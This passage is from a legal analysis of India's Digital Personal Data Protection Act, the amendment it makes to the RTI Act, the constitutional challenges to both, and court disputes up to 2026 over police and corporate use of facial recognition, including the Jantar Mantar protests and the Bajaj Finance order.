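The Data Protection Board hears complaints and imposes penalties. Section 28 requires it to function as an independent body, but the central government appoints all its members to two-year terms, which it can renew. Under the Rules, the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs the committee that recommends a chairperson. The committee's other members are two senior officials and two experts picked by the government. Nayak argues that this breaches the separation of powers, because the government will often be a party before the Board. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason not to upset the government. The safeguard is an appeal to the existing telecommunications tribunal.

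Chandrachud did not say in 2017 how the regulator should be designed, so the Board does not contradict any specific requirement of his. Critics of the Board have to rely on the purpose of the positive duty, which is to give people real protection, and on general principles about who may judge a dispute.

A person with a complaint must first take it to the company, which may choose its own deadline for responding, up to ninety days. She can then go to the Board, which has six months to complete an inquiry and can extend the period by three months at a time. If the Board finds a "significant" breach, a term the Act does not define, it may impose a penalty of up to 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion rupees) for poor security. The money goes to the Consolidated Fund, and the victim gets no compensation. If the Board thinks her complaint is frivolous, it may order her to pay costs.

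The Act also deletes section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which had allowed people to claim compensation from companies whose careless security harmed them. Section 39 bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Board has power to decide. Bobde wrote in 2017 that privacy can support an ordinary claim against a private person, and it is unclear whether such claims survive. A claimant could argue that the bar does not cover suits for damages, because the Board has no power to award them. In another petition, Geeta Sheshu and a co-petitioner argue that what Fox Mandal call the "compensation vacuum" is a retreat from both the 2017 ruling and the Srikrishna committee's report.

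### What the law means for AI

The Act does not mention artificial intelligence, but its definition of processing covers any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, including combining the data. A bank that trains a model on its customers' records is therefore processing personal data and needs consent or one of the section 7 grounds, unless an exclusion applies. Two of the exclusions are broad enough to matter to most developers.

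Section 3(c)(ii) excludes from the Act any personal data that a person has made public herself, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The Act gives the example of a woman who blogs her views. A developer can copy her posts into a training set without notice or consent, and she cannot use the Act to have them erased. The exclusion does not cover a photograph of her that a friend posted, or medical records that a hacker leaked. Software that collects pages in bulk cannot easily distinguish excluded data from data the Act protects.

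It is harder to say whether the Act protects inferences. Suppose a company runs a model over the woman's public posts and concludes that she has depression. She never published the diagnosis, so a court could hold that the Act protects it. The company would reply that it used only public data. Chandrachud's aggregation argument supports the woman, but the test in section 3 applies to each item separately.

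The research exemption in section 17(2)(b) covers processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided that no one uses the data to take a decision specific to the person they concern. The Rules require such processing to meet standards that include lawfulness, reasonable security and using only necessary data. Neither the Act nor the Rules define research or confine it to universities, so a company developing a commercial model may try to claim the exemption. The condition may also allow one person's data to be used in decisions about others. If a lender trains a model on one woman's repayment history and uses it to refuse her neighbour a loan, it has taken no decision specific to the woman. The exemption does not cover the neighbour's own data, because the lender used them to decide about the neighbour.

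Only one duty in the Rules, set out in Rule 13(3), concerns algorithms directly. It applies to "Significant Data Fiduciaries", which the government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to electoral democracy. They must take care to verify that their technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are not likely to endanger people's rights. The rule lists the software's functions as hosting, display, uploading, modification, publishing, transmission, storage, updating and sharing. This list fits a social media feed well, but it does not mention scoring people or predicting what they will do, and a company could argue that the rule does not cover systems that do these things. Designated companies must also carry out a yearly impact assessment and audit and send the significant findings to the Board, but the Rules do not require them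 to publish anything.

The Act gives people no general right to refuse an automated decision, to have a human review it or to learn the reasons for it. European law gives a qualified right against decisions made solely by automated means. The nearest Indian provision, section 8(3), requires anyone who uses personal data to make a decision that affects a person to ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. This would help a widow whose pension stops because a database wrongly lists her as dead, but not if her records are correct and software has scored her as a likely fraud. The government can also exempt start-ups and other companies it chooses from section 8(3).

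Section 9(3) gives children stronger protection by forbidding tracking them, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them, though the Rules make exceptions for schools, clinics and some other users. For adults, the profiling that Chandrachud described in 2017 remains lawful if the company has valid consent.

### The change to the Right to Information Act

The Act's most disputed provision, section 44(3), rewrites section 8(1)(j) of the RTI Act, which Chandrachud had cited in 2017 (at page 809 of the Supreme Court Reports) as an example of a statutory clause that protects privacy. The old clause allowed an official to withhold personal information if its release had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or would invade someone's privacy without justification, unless the larger public interest justified releasing it. A proviso barred officials from refusing a citizen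 information that could not be refused to Parliament or a state legislature. The new clause drops these conditions and exempts "information which relates to personal information".

Suppose a villager suspects that a ration dealer is drawing grain in the names of people who have moved away, and asks for the list of beneficiaries. Under the old clause, the official had to consider whether the list concerned a public activity, which it plainly does, but the new clause lets her refuse because the list contains names. Prashant Bhushan, one of the petitioners' lawyers, gave ration cards and pending charges against public officials as examples of what the government could now withhold. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Revisiting Right to Information in India* points out that the RTI Act does not define personal data, and that the DPDP Act defines it as any data about an identifiable individual, which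 covers almost anything about a person.

The government presents the RTI amendment as a consequence of *Puttaswamy* (2017). In a written reply to Parliament, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that the amendment balances privacy with the right to information and does not restrict disclosure, according to Storyboard18's *DPDP Act aligns RTI with Right to Privacy*. The Hindu reported that the Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, took a similar view in a legal opinion. He said the Supreme Court had "mandated" this balance in the privacy case, and pointed to section 8(2) of the RTI Act, which Parliament did not change. That section lets an authority release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm.

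Section 8(2) is the government's best argument, but it does not restore the old position. The opinion describes it as requiring disclosure, but it says only that a public authority "may" allow access. Under the old clause, much information about public activity was never exempt, so a citizen did not have to show that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm. She now has to show this in every case. *Puttaswamy* (2017) does not require the new wording either. Chandrachud cited the clause with its balancing conditions intact, and nothing in the passage suggests that he thought it protected privacy too little.

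The petitioners rely on the same ruling for its proportionality test. They argue that the right to information is part of free speech under Article 19(1)(a), that the state may limit it only by proportionate means, and that a blanket exemption cannot be the least restrictive way to protect privacy. They attribute a five-part test to the 2017 case, but the 2018 Aadhaar majority is better authority for requiring the least restrictive means.

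The petitioners also contend that privacy can never justify a limit on free speech because Article 19(2) does not list it among the permitted grounds. That argument would also defeat the old clause, which protected privacy too and which the petitioners want restored. In *Subhash Chandra Agarwal* (2019), a case about access to the court's own records, five judges applied the old clause by weighing privacy against the public interest. Chandrachud wrote a concurring opinion. Bhushan relies on the decision to argue that the balance was already settled and that the amendment upsets it.

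The government's position protects a real privacy interest, since welfare records can reveal a person's illness, caste or poverty, and neighbours may misuse this information. But the old clause already let officials withhold such details when no public interest required their release. Information requests are also one of the main ways poor people can question officials about their benefits, which Chandrachud had wanted them to be able to do.

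### The challenge in the Supreme Court

On 16 February 2026 the court issued notice on the first petitions and refused to suspend the Act. The Tribune quoted Chief Justice Surya Kant as calling the issue "complex but interesting" and suggesting that "some ironing out of the creases" might be needed. The Hindu (2026) reported that the court had referred the petitions to a Constitution Bench, which has at least five judges. In March the judges took up another petition. *Interesting Question Is What's Public Data & Personal Data?* (Bawa, 2026) reported that they also meant to examine the boundary between public and private data.

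Three judges, Kant, Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana, heard the petitioners on 7 August. Bagchi asked whether Parliament could impose a "blanket prohibition" on disclosing digital personal information or had "to adopt a proportionate approach", Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* Bagchi also said that the state seemed to have chosen a more cautious course, and asked whether the law's distinction between digital personal data and other information was reasonably connected to the law's purpose.

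Those two questions point to different tests. The second test comes from the guarantee of equality in Article 14, and the government can usually satisfy it by showing a rational connection. Under proportionality, the judges would also look for a less restrictive alternative. The old clause is an obvious candidate, so the amendment is much more likely to be struck down if the judges insist on proportionality. Bhushan raised a further difficulty for the government, which is that the new clause is not limited to digital data, so an official can use it to withhold a paper file.

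Journalists also object that the DPDP Act dropped the exemption for journalism in the Srikrishna committee's draft. Section 7 does not list reporting among the uses that need no consent. Read literally, the Act would require a reporter who obtains a minister's leaked bank records to seek the minister's consent before using them. Nisha Bhambhani made this argument at the August hearing. Kant answered that the balance "has to be worked out with the right to privacy", and Bagchi noted that journalists have no special exemption under the RTI Act either, beyond the protection of Article 19(1)(a).

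On 27 October the Digital News Publishers Association filed a petition for 21 publishers. Its members include The Indian Express, The Hindu, Network18, which belongs to Mukesh Ambani's business group, and NDTV, which belongs to Gautam Adani's (Roy and Chatterjee, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, 2026). The association's counsel, Madhavi Divan, told the judges that a consent requirement "will close down the newsroom" (The News Minute, *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition*, 2026). The petition also challenges the government's power to demand information under section 36, which could expose a newspaper's sources.

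The government could address part of the publishers' case without going back to Parliament, because section 17(5) lets it temporarily exempt classes of data fiduciaries from any provision. News organisations would then depend on the goodwill of the government they report on. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists that filed its own petition, goes beyond a press exception and asks the court to restore every citizen's access to information in the public interest.

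Kant refused to suspend the law without hearing the government, but issued notice on the request for a stay. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the court had listed the publishers' petition for 17 November, together with the pending cases. Accounts of what happened that day are hard to find, and it is unclear whether the judges heard the case. A stay or a judgment would have drawn wide coverage, so the RTI amendment very probably remained in force in early December 2026.

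## Facial recognition and automated decisions before the courts, up to 2026

Facial recognition software measures a face in an image and compares the measurements with those of stored faces. Banks use it to confirm a customer's identity. The software compares her face with the record of the person she says she is, and if the check fails she can usually show a document instead. Police also use it to search crowds, comparing each face on camera with every face on a list. The people filmed have not claimed an identity for the software to check, and most never learn that the comparison took place. The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India* describes around 100 live cameras that search in this way at Howrah station in Kolkata, which about a million people use each day.

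In its 2018 Aadhaar judgment, the Supreme Court ruled on a system for confirming people's identities. Indian courts have said much less about the use of facial recognition to search crowds, although petitioners have been asking them to address the issue since 2021.

### The first challenges and official policy

The earliest prominent case is *S. Q. Masood v. State of Telangana*. Police in Hyderabad stopped Masood, a social activist, in the street during a Covid lockdown in May 2021, told him to remove his mask and photographed him. He asked the police what law allowed this, received no reply and petitioned the Telangana High Court. He argues that no statute authorises the state's use of facial recognition and that it is neither necessary nor proportionate. In January 2022, the court asked the state to respond. The case was very probably still pending in early December 2026, so other courts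 can use its arguments but cannot cite it as a precedent.

Masood had more success in a Supreme Court case about ration cards. Telangana had cancelled about 1.9 million cards since 2016, partly with software that combined records from different departments and flagged households as ineligible. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in the field. Families had lost food because of a computer match, which is close to what Chandrachud objected to when he wrote about algorithms and rights in his Aadhaar dissent. The order gave practical relief but set no general rule on when officials may act on a program's output.

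In 2022 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper on facial recognition that cites *Puttaswamy* (2017) and treats its three-part test as the standard for using the technology. The paper deals mostly with confirming identities, because its main case study is Digi Yatra, a voluntary airport scheme in which passengers show their faces instead of their documents. The paper has no legal force, but litigants now use it against the state. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026) cites the paper's warnings about biased models, opaque algorithms, weak privacy protection and the lack of any way to complain.

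The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the government issued in November 2025, advise against a general AI statute for now, rely on existing laws and treat privacy mainly as a matter for the DPDP Act. NITI Aayog organised its recommendations around the three-part test, but the Guidelines do not. Relying on the DPDP Act leaves a large gap for police cameras, because the Act exempts most crime-related processing from its duties. Anyone who objects to such cameras has to go to court and rely on the Constitution.

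### The Jantar Mantar dispute

Delhi Police first obtained facial recognition to trace missing children, following a Delhi High Court direction in 2018, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. That year they told the court that the software was only 2 per cent accurate. Reports then emerged that they were using it at the 2019 protests against a new citizenship law. In Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*, a police spokesperson said the force had started with a dataset of terror suspects and later added people with criminal records, and "law and order suspects" whom officers had picked out from archived video.

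On 20 June 2026 a protest movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) and several student groups began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over alleged irregularities in the national medical entrance examination. *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal* (Jain, 2026) reports that protesters tried to march to Parliament on 20 July and clashed with police, who put the crowd at more than 30,000. The police then placed four facial recognition units at the site's entrances and exits. By 25 July they said they had identified over 2,500 people with criminal backgrounds, according to The Week (2026).

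The litigation began while the protest was still going on. Kava and Karunakaran reported on 23 July that a public interest petition had brought the police's surveillance before the Delhi High Court. On 28 July A. A. Rahim, a Communist member of the upper house of Parliament, filed a petition in the Supreme Court. He alleges that officers also scanned faces through smart spectacles and from a surveillance van, took fingerprints at random with a phone application, and put up no signs to warn people. He asks the court to stop facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until a valid statute authorises it, and to have the protesters' data deleted. *Supreme Court agrees to hear plea challenging facial recognition, biometric surveillance* (webindia123, 2026) reported that on 13 August Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Bagchi and Mohana agreed to examine the petition and joined it to other cases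 about the protests. The judges made no finding on Rahim's allegations.

The police replied in an affidavit, which Roy reported on 18 August in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, and that it "does not automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles" of everyone present. They also said their records cover people accused of serious offences and leave out petty matters such as traffic fines. According to Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest*, they promised that officers would check in the field whether a person had been at the protests before taking any action.

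On 1 September the Supreme Court used Article 142, which lets it make any order needed for complete justice, to quash the criminal cases against the protesters. But it allowed the police to open a fresh case against the 2,873, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*. The court described them as people with "serious and grave criminal antecedents", according to The Week's report of the order. Yet officials had told the press in July that 989 of them had serious criminal records, according to Hindustan Times' *Murder, rape, narcotics* (2026). The court thus let the police act on a list produced by the software before deciding whether using the software was lawful.

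Three days later the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) described an investigation that found 25 of the people on the list had been in jail at the time. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* reports that a newspaper compared police, jail and court records for 205 of those flagged, and that at least 25, or 12 per cent, were in Delhi prisons on the dates when the system placed them at the protest.

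That percentage cannot be extrapolated to the whole list, because the newspaper had chosen people accused of murder, attempted murder, rape and child sexual offences, who are more likely than others to be in custody. But jail records can only show errors involving people who were in custody, so this check would have missed a case where the software confused a protester with someone who was at home that day. The true error rate could be lower or higher than 12 per cent, and the police had said that further verification was pending.

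### Does a police order count as law?

The three-part test begins with legality. The Home Ministry told a member of Parliament that the Delhi system tracks "suspected individuals or known criminals" under a police order of 9 June 2022, according to The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*. Rahim argues that such an order is not a law, and adds that the force's standing orders on protests do not mention facial recognition.

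His best authority is *Kharak Singh* (1962), in which the judges struck down the night visits because the police regulation behind them was only a departmental instruction with no statutory basis, and so was not "law" under Article 21. The 2017 ruling left this part of the decision intact. The first condition would be meaningless if the police could authorise their own intrusions.

The police therefore need a statute. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 lets them take measurements, but, as Rahim reads it, only from people whom the state has convicted, arrested, detained preventively or ordered to give security for good behaviour. Two students have challenged the Act, and in February 2026 the Delhi High Court asked the government to answer their petition, according to ThePrint's *Delhi HC seeks Centre’s stand on plea against criminal law* (2026). The police said in their affidavit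 that they comply with statute in holding the biometrics of people with records. That may well justify keeping the stored biometrics, but each comparison also uses the face of someone walking past the camera, whom nobody has arrested.

According to Roy, the affidavit also says that the technology captures only the faces of people already booked for offences. This cannot be literally true of a search, because the software has to detect and measure a face before it can tell whether the face is on the list. The police therefore have to scan passers-by, though they can fairly say that they do not keep a profile of each one.

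Defenders of the scanning could make a stronger argument, that it may not intrude on privacy at all. An officer at a barricade may recognise a burglar she once arrested, and nobody thinks she needs a statute for that. The Aadhaar majority confined Article 21 to matters in which people reasonably expect privacy, and a protester shows her face to thousands of strangers. But Chandrachud wrote in 2017 that a person does not lose her privacy merely by being in a public place, though she may expect less of it there. His point about aggregation also helps the petitioners, because a camera network can link far more faces than an officer could remember to names, police files and earlier protests.

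### Aim and proportionality

Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, and after the clashes of 20 July the police had reason to expect more of it. Their search for people with criminal records is harder to connect with that aim, because a person with a record has the same right as anyone else to attend a peaceful protest. Civilsdaily notes that the affidavit does not specify whether the 2,873 were accused, convicted or merely named in a case. It also puts 1,884 of them in a residual category outside the named serious offences. Brut points out that the figure does not show that any of them broke the law at Jantar Mantar.

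Under the 2018 majority's version of proportionality, a milder measure counts against the state only if it would work equally well. Rahim suggests barricades, access checks, ordinary video and the large police presence already there. Whether these would work equally well depends on how a court describes the aim. They might if the aim is to prevent violence, but officers with barricades cannot match software at finding particular people among 30,000, and a court that accepts this second aim has nearly decided the point in the state's favour. The petitioners would do better to propose a milder form of facial recognition that would catch the same fugitives, with a short list of people whom courts have ordered the police to arrest, signs at the entrances, and immediate deletion of every face that does not match.

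Deletion matters because, according to a press report cited by Rahim, a senior officer said that the police were following no retention guidelines and might keep the footage indefinitely. The affidavit's denial that the system builds profiles could still be true, but police who keep the raw video can search it later against a longer list, and the force has identified suspects from archived video before.

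Accuracy also bears on proportionality. In an invented example, 10,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are wanted, and the software wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of the others to someone on the wanted list. It produces about 10 false alerts (9,990 × 0.001), so even if it finds all 10 wanted people, about half of its alerts are wrong. The table varies the false-match rate.

| False match rate per passer-by (invented) | False alerts | Correct alerts, if the software finds all ten | Share of alerts that are wrong |
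|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 10 | 9% |

The rate of false matches depends on the length of the list as well as the quality of the software. If any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a passer-by compared with 1,000 faces has about a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match, and one compared with 100,000 faces has about a 10 per cent chance. A bank confirming one customer's identity avoids this problem because it makes only one comparison.

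Delhi Police said in 2022 that they treat a similarity score of 80 per cent as a match. The score measures how alike two images are, so 80 per cent does not mean that a match is right four times out of five. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more of the people the police want. No statute sets the threshold, and Rahim calls the 80 per cent figure arbitrary and scientifically unvalidated.

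A false alert does limited harm if an officer checks it properly, so the promise of field verification is important to the state's case, but past practice gives reason to doubt it. The Wire and the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* found cases in which police had arrested people solely on a face match, without solid corroborating evidence. One man whose case involved the technology, arrested in north-east Delhi in March 2020, spent more than four and a half years in jail before he got bail. Investigative reporters look for bad cases, so their findings do not establish how common such arrests are, but they show that a promise to verify gives little protection unless someone outside the police can enforce it.

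### Lost pilgrims and wanted men

The state's case is strongest when the police are looking for a missing person. A family that reports a child missing wants the police to search, a stranger flagged by mistake faces only a short conversation, and officers can delete the other faces at once. The state also has a good argument for using the technology in serious criminal cases, because no officer can memorise thousands of photographs and a murder suspect has no right to stay hidden in a crowd.

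On 22 November 2026, Chandrachud adjudicated a debate in New Delhi alongside another former Chief Justice, U. U. Lalit, and the senior advocate Abhishek Manu Singhvi. The debate was on whether privacy should prevent the state from using surveillance technology. *When does surveillance violate privacy?*, by Saluja and Thyagarajan, reports that he compared the use of facial recognition to find missing pilgrims at the Maha Kumbh, a vast Hindu festival, with its reported use at Jantar Mantar. He asked what makes the difference if one is constitutional and the other is not: "Is it the place, the purpose, or the person?" His questions tested the speakers and do not show how he would decide the case. They also have no legal force, as he had retired two years earlier.

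He put this question to Rajiv Shakdher, a former High Court chief justice who was arguing against surveillance. Shakdher answered that both uses need a valid statute, even for a benevolent purpose. He accepted that police may legitimately use the technology in public places, for instance to find missing people, but objected to using it to learn people's political views or whom they love.

Chandrachud also asked Balbir Singh, a senior advocate on the other side, whether a standing order that lets police film crowds could authorise them to identify individual protesters. Singh conceded that executive instructions might not meet the requirement of law, but maintained that surveillance under a valid statute could be permissible. He added that only the state has the resources to protect people from cybercrime and "digital arrest" scams. Singh was speaking in a debate, so his concession does not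 bind the government, but it shows that even an advocate who favours surveillance sees the first condition as hard to meet.

Shakdher's answer follows from the test, which first requires a search to have a basis in law, whatever its purpose. The purpose affects whether the search has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Searching for lost pilgrims without a statute that authorises it is therefore open to the same objection as the scanning at Jantar Mantar, although few people would bring that case. Place also matters, because a protest engages the freedoms of speech and assembly in Article 19. On the approach that Nariman and Bobde took in 2017, the state would have to justify the scanning under both Article 19 and Article 21.

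### Companies that scan their customers

On 27 November 2026, Justice Jasmeet Singh of the Delhi High Court restricted the use of facial recognition by three lenders and brokers in the Bajaj group. Dhananjay Bhole had complained that AI-enabled cameras at Bajaj Finance's branches and dealers' stores captured and profiled visitors. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court bars Bajaj Finance from using AI-facial recognition cameras* that the companies may still use the cameras for "know your customer" checks, which financial firms must carry out to verify customers' identities. They may not collect or use the data for any other purpose, or share it with anyone, including other companies in the group.

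The judge thus allowed the companies to confirm a customer's identity but stopped them from scanning everyone who walks in. Jha describes the ban as applying to scans without consent, but the operative words he quotes make no exception for visitors who consent.

The court said that profiling customers by matching their faces with Aadhaar data raises a serious question of privacy. Thapliyal (2026), in *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns*, reports a broader concern about the growing use of AI to collect biometric data. In the reasons Jha quotes, the judge points to the spread of banking and AI-based fraud and calls the petitioner's privacy "of paramount importance". Those reasons do not cite *Puttaswamy* (2017), and it is unclear from press accounts whether the full order relies on it. The judge sent two wider questions to a two-judge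 bench: whether Bajaj's privacy policy is lawful, and whether the Reserve Bank should forbid such lenders to collect face data through AI cameras without express consent.

That bench could base a constitutional ruling against a private company on *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), which arose from a minister's remarks about a gang rape. Four of the five judges held that people can enforce the rights in Articles 19 and 21 against private persons as well as the state, and that the state must protect a person's liberty under Article 21 when a private party threatens it. Justice Nagarathna dissented on direct enforcement and would generally have left people to ordinary legal remedies against each other.

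The majority went further than Chandrachud had in 2017, when he looked to legislation to control companies. Since privacy is part of Article 21, the majority's holding should cover a lender's cameras. But the majority did not explain how to judge a company's conduct, and the three-part test does not suit companies well. A shop does not need a statute to film its own doorway, and its aim is usually profit, which is lawful but is not a state aim. A court could still ask whether the company needs the data for the service the customer came for, and whether the customer had a real choice. Jasmeet Singh came close to asking the first question when he limited the cameras to identity checks in his order.

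A constitutional claim is also a cumbersome remedy for someone buying a phone on credit in a shop. Once the main duties of the DPDP Act begin in May 2027, the customer will be able to complain to the Data Protection Board if a company that relies on her consent breaks the Act's rules, without having to prove a breach of Article 21.
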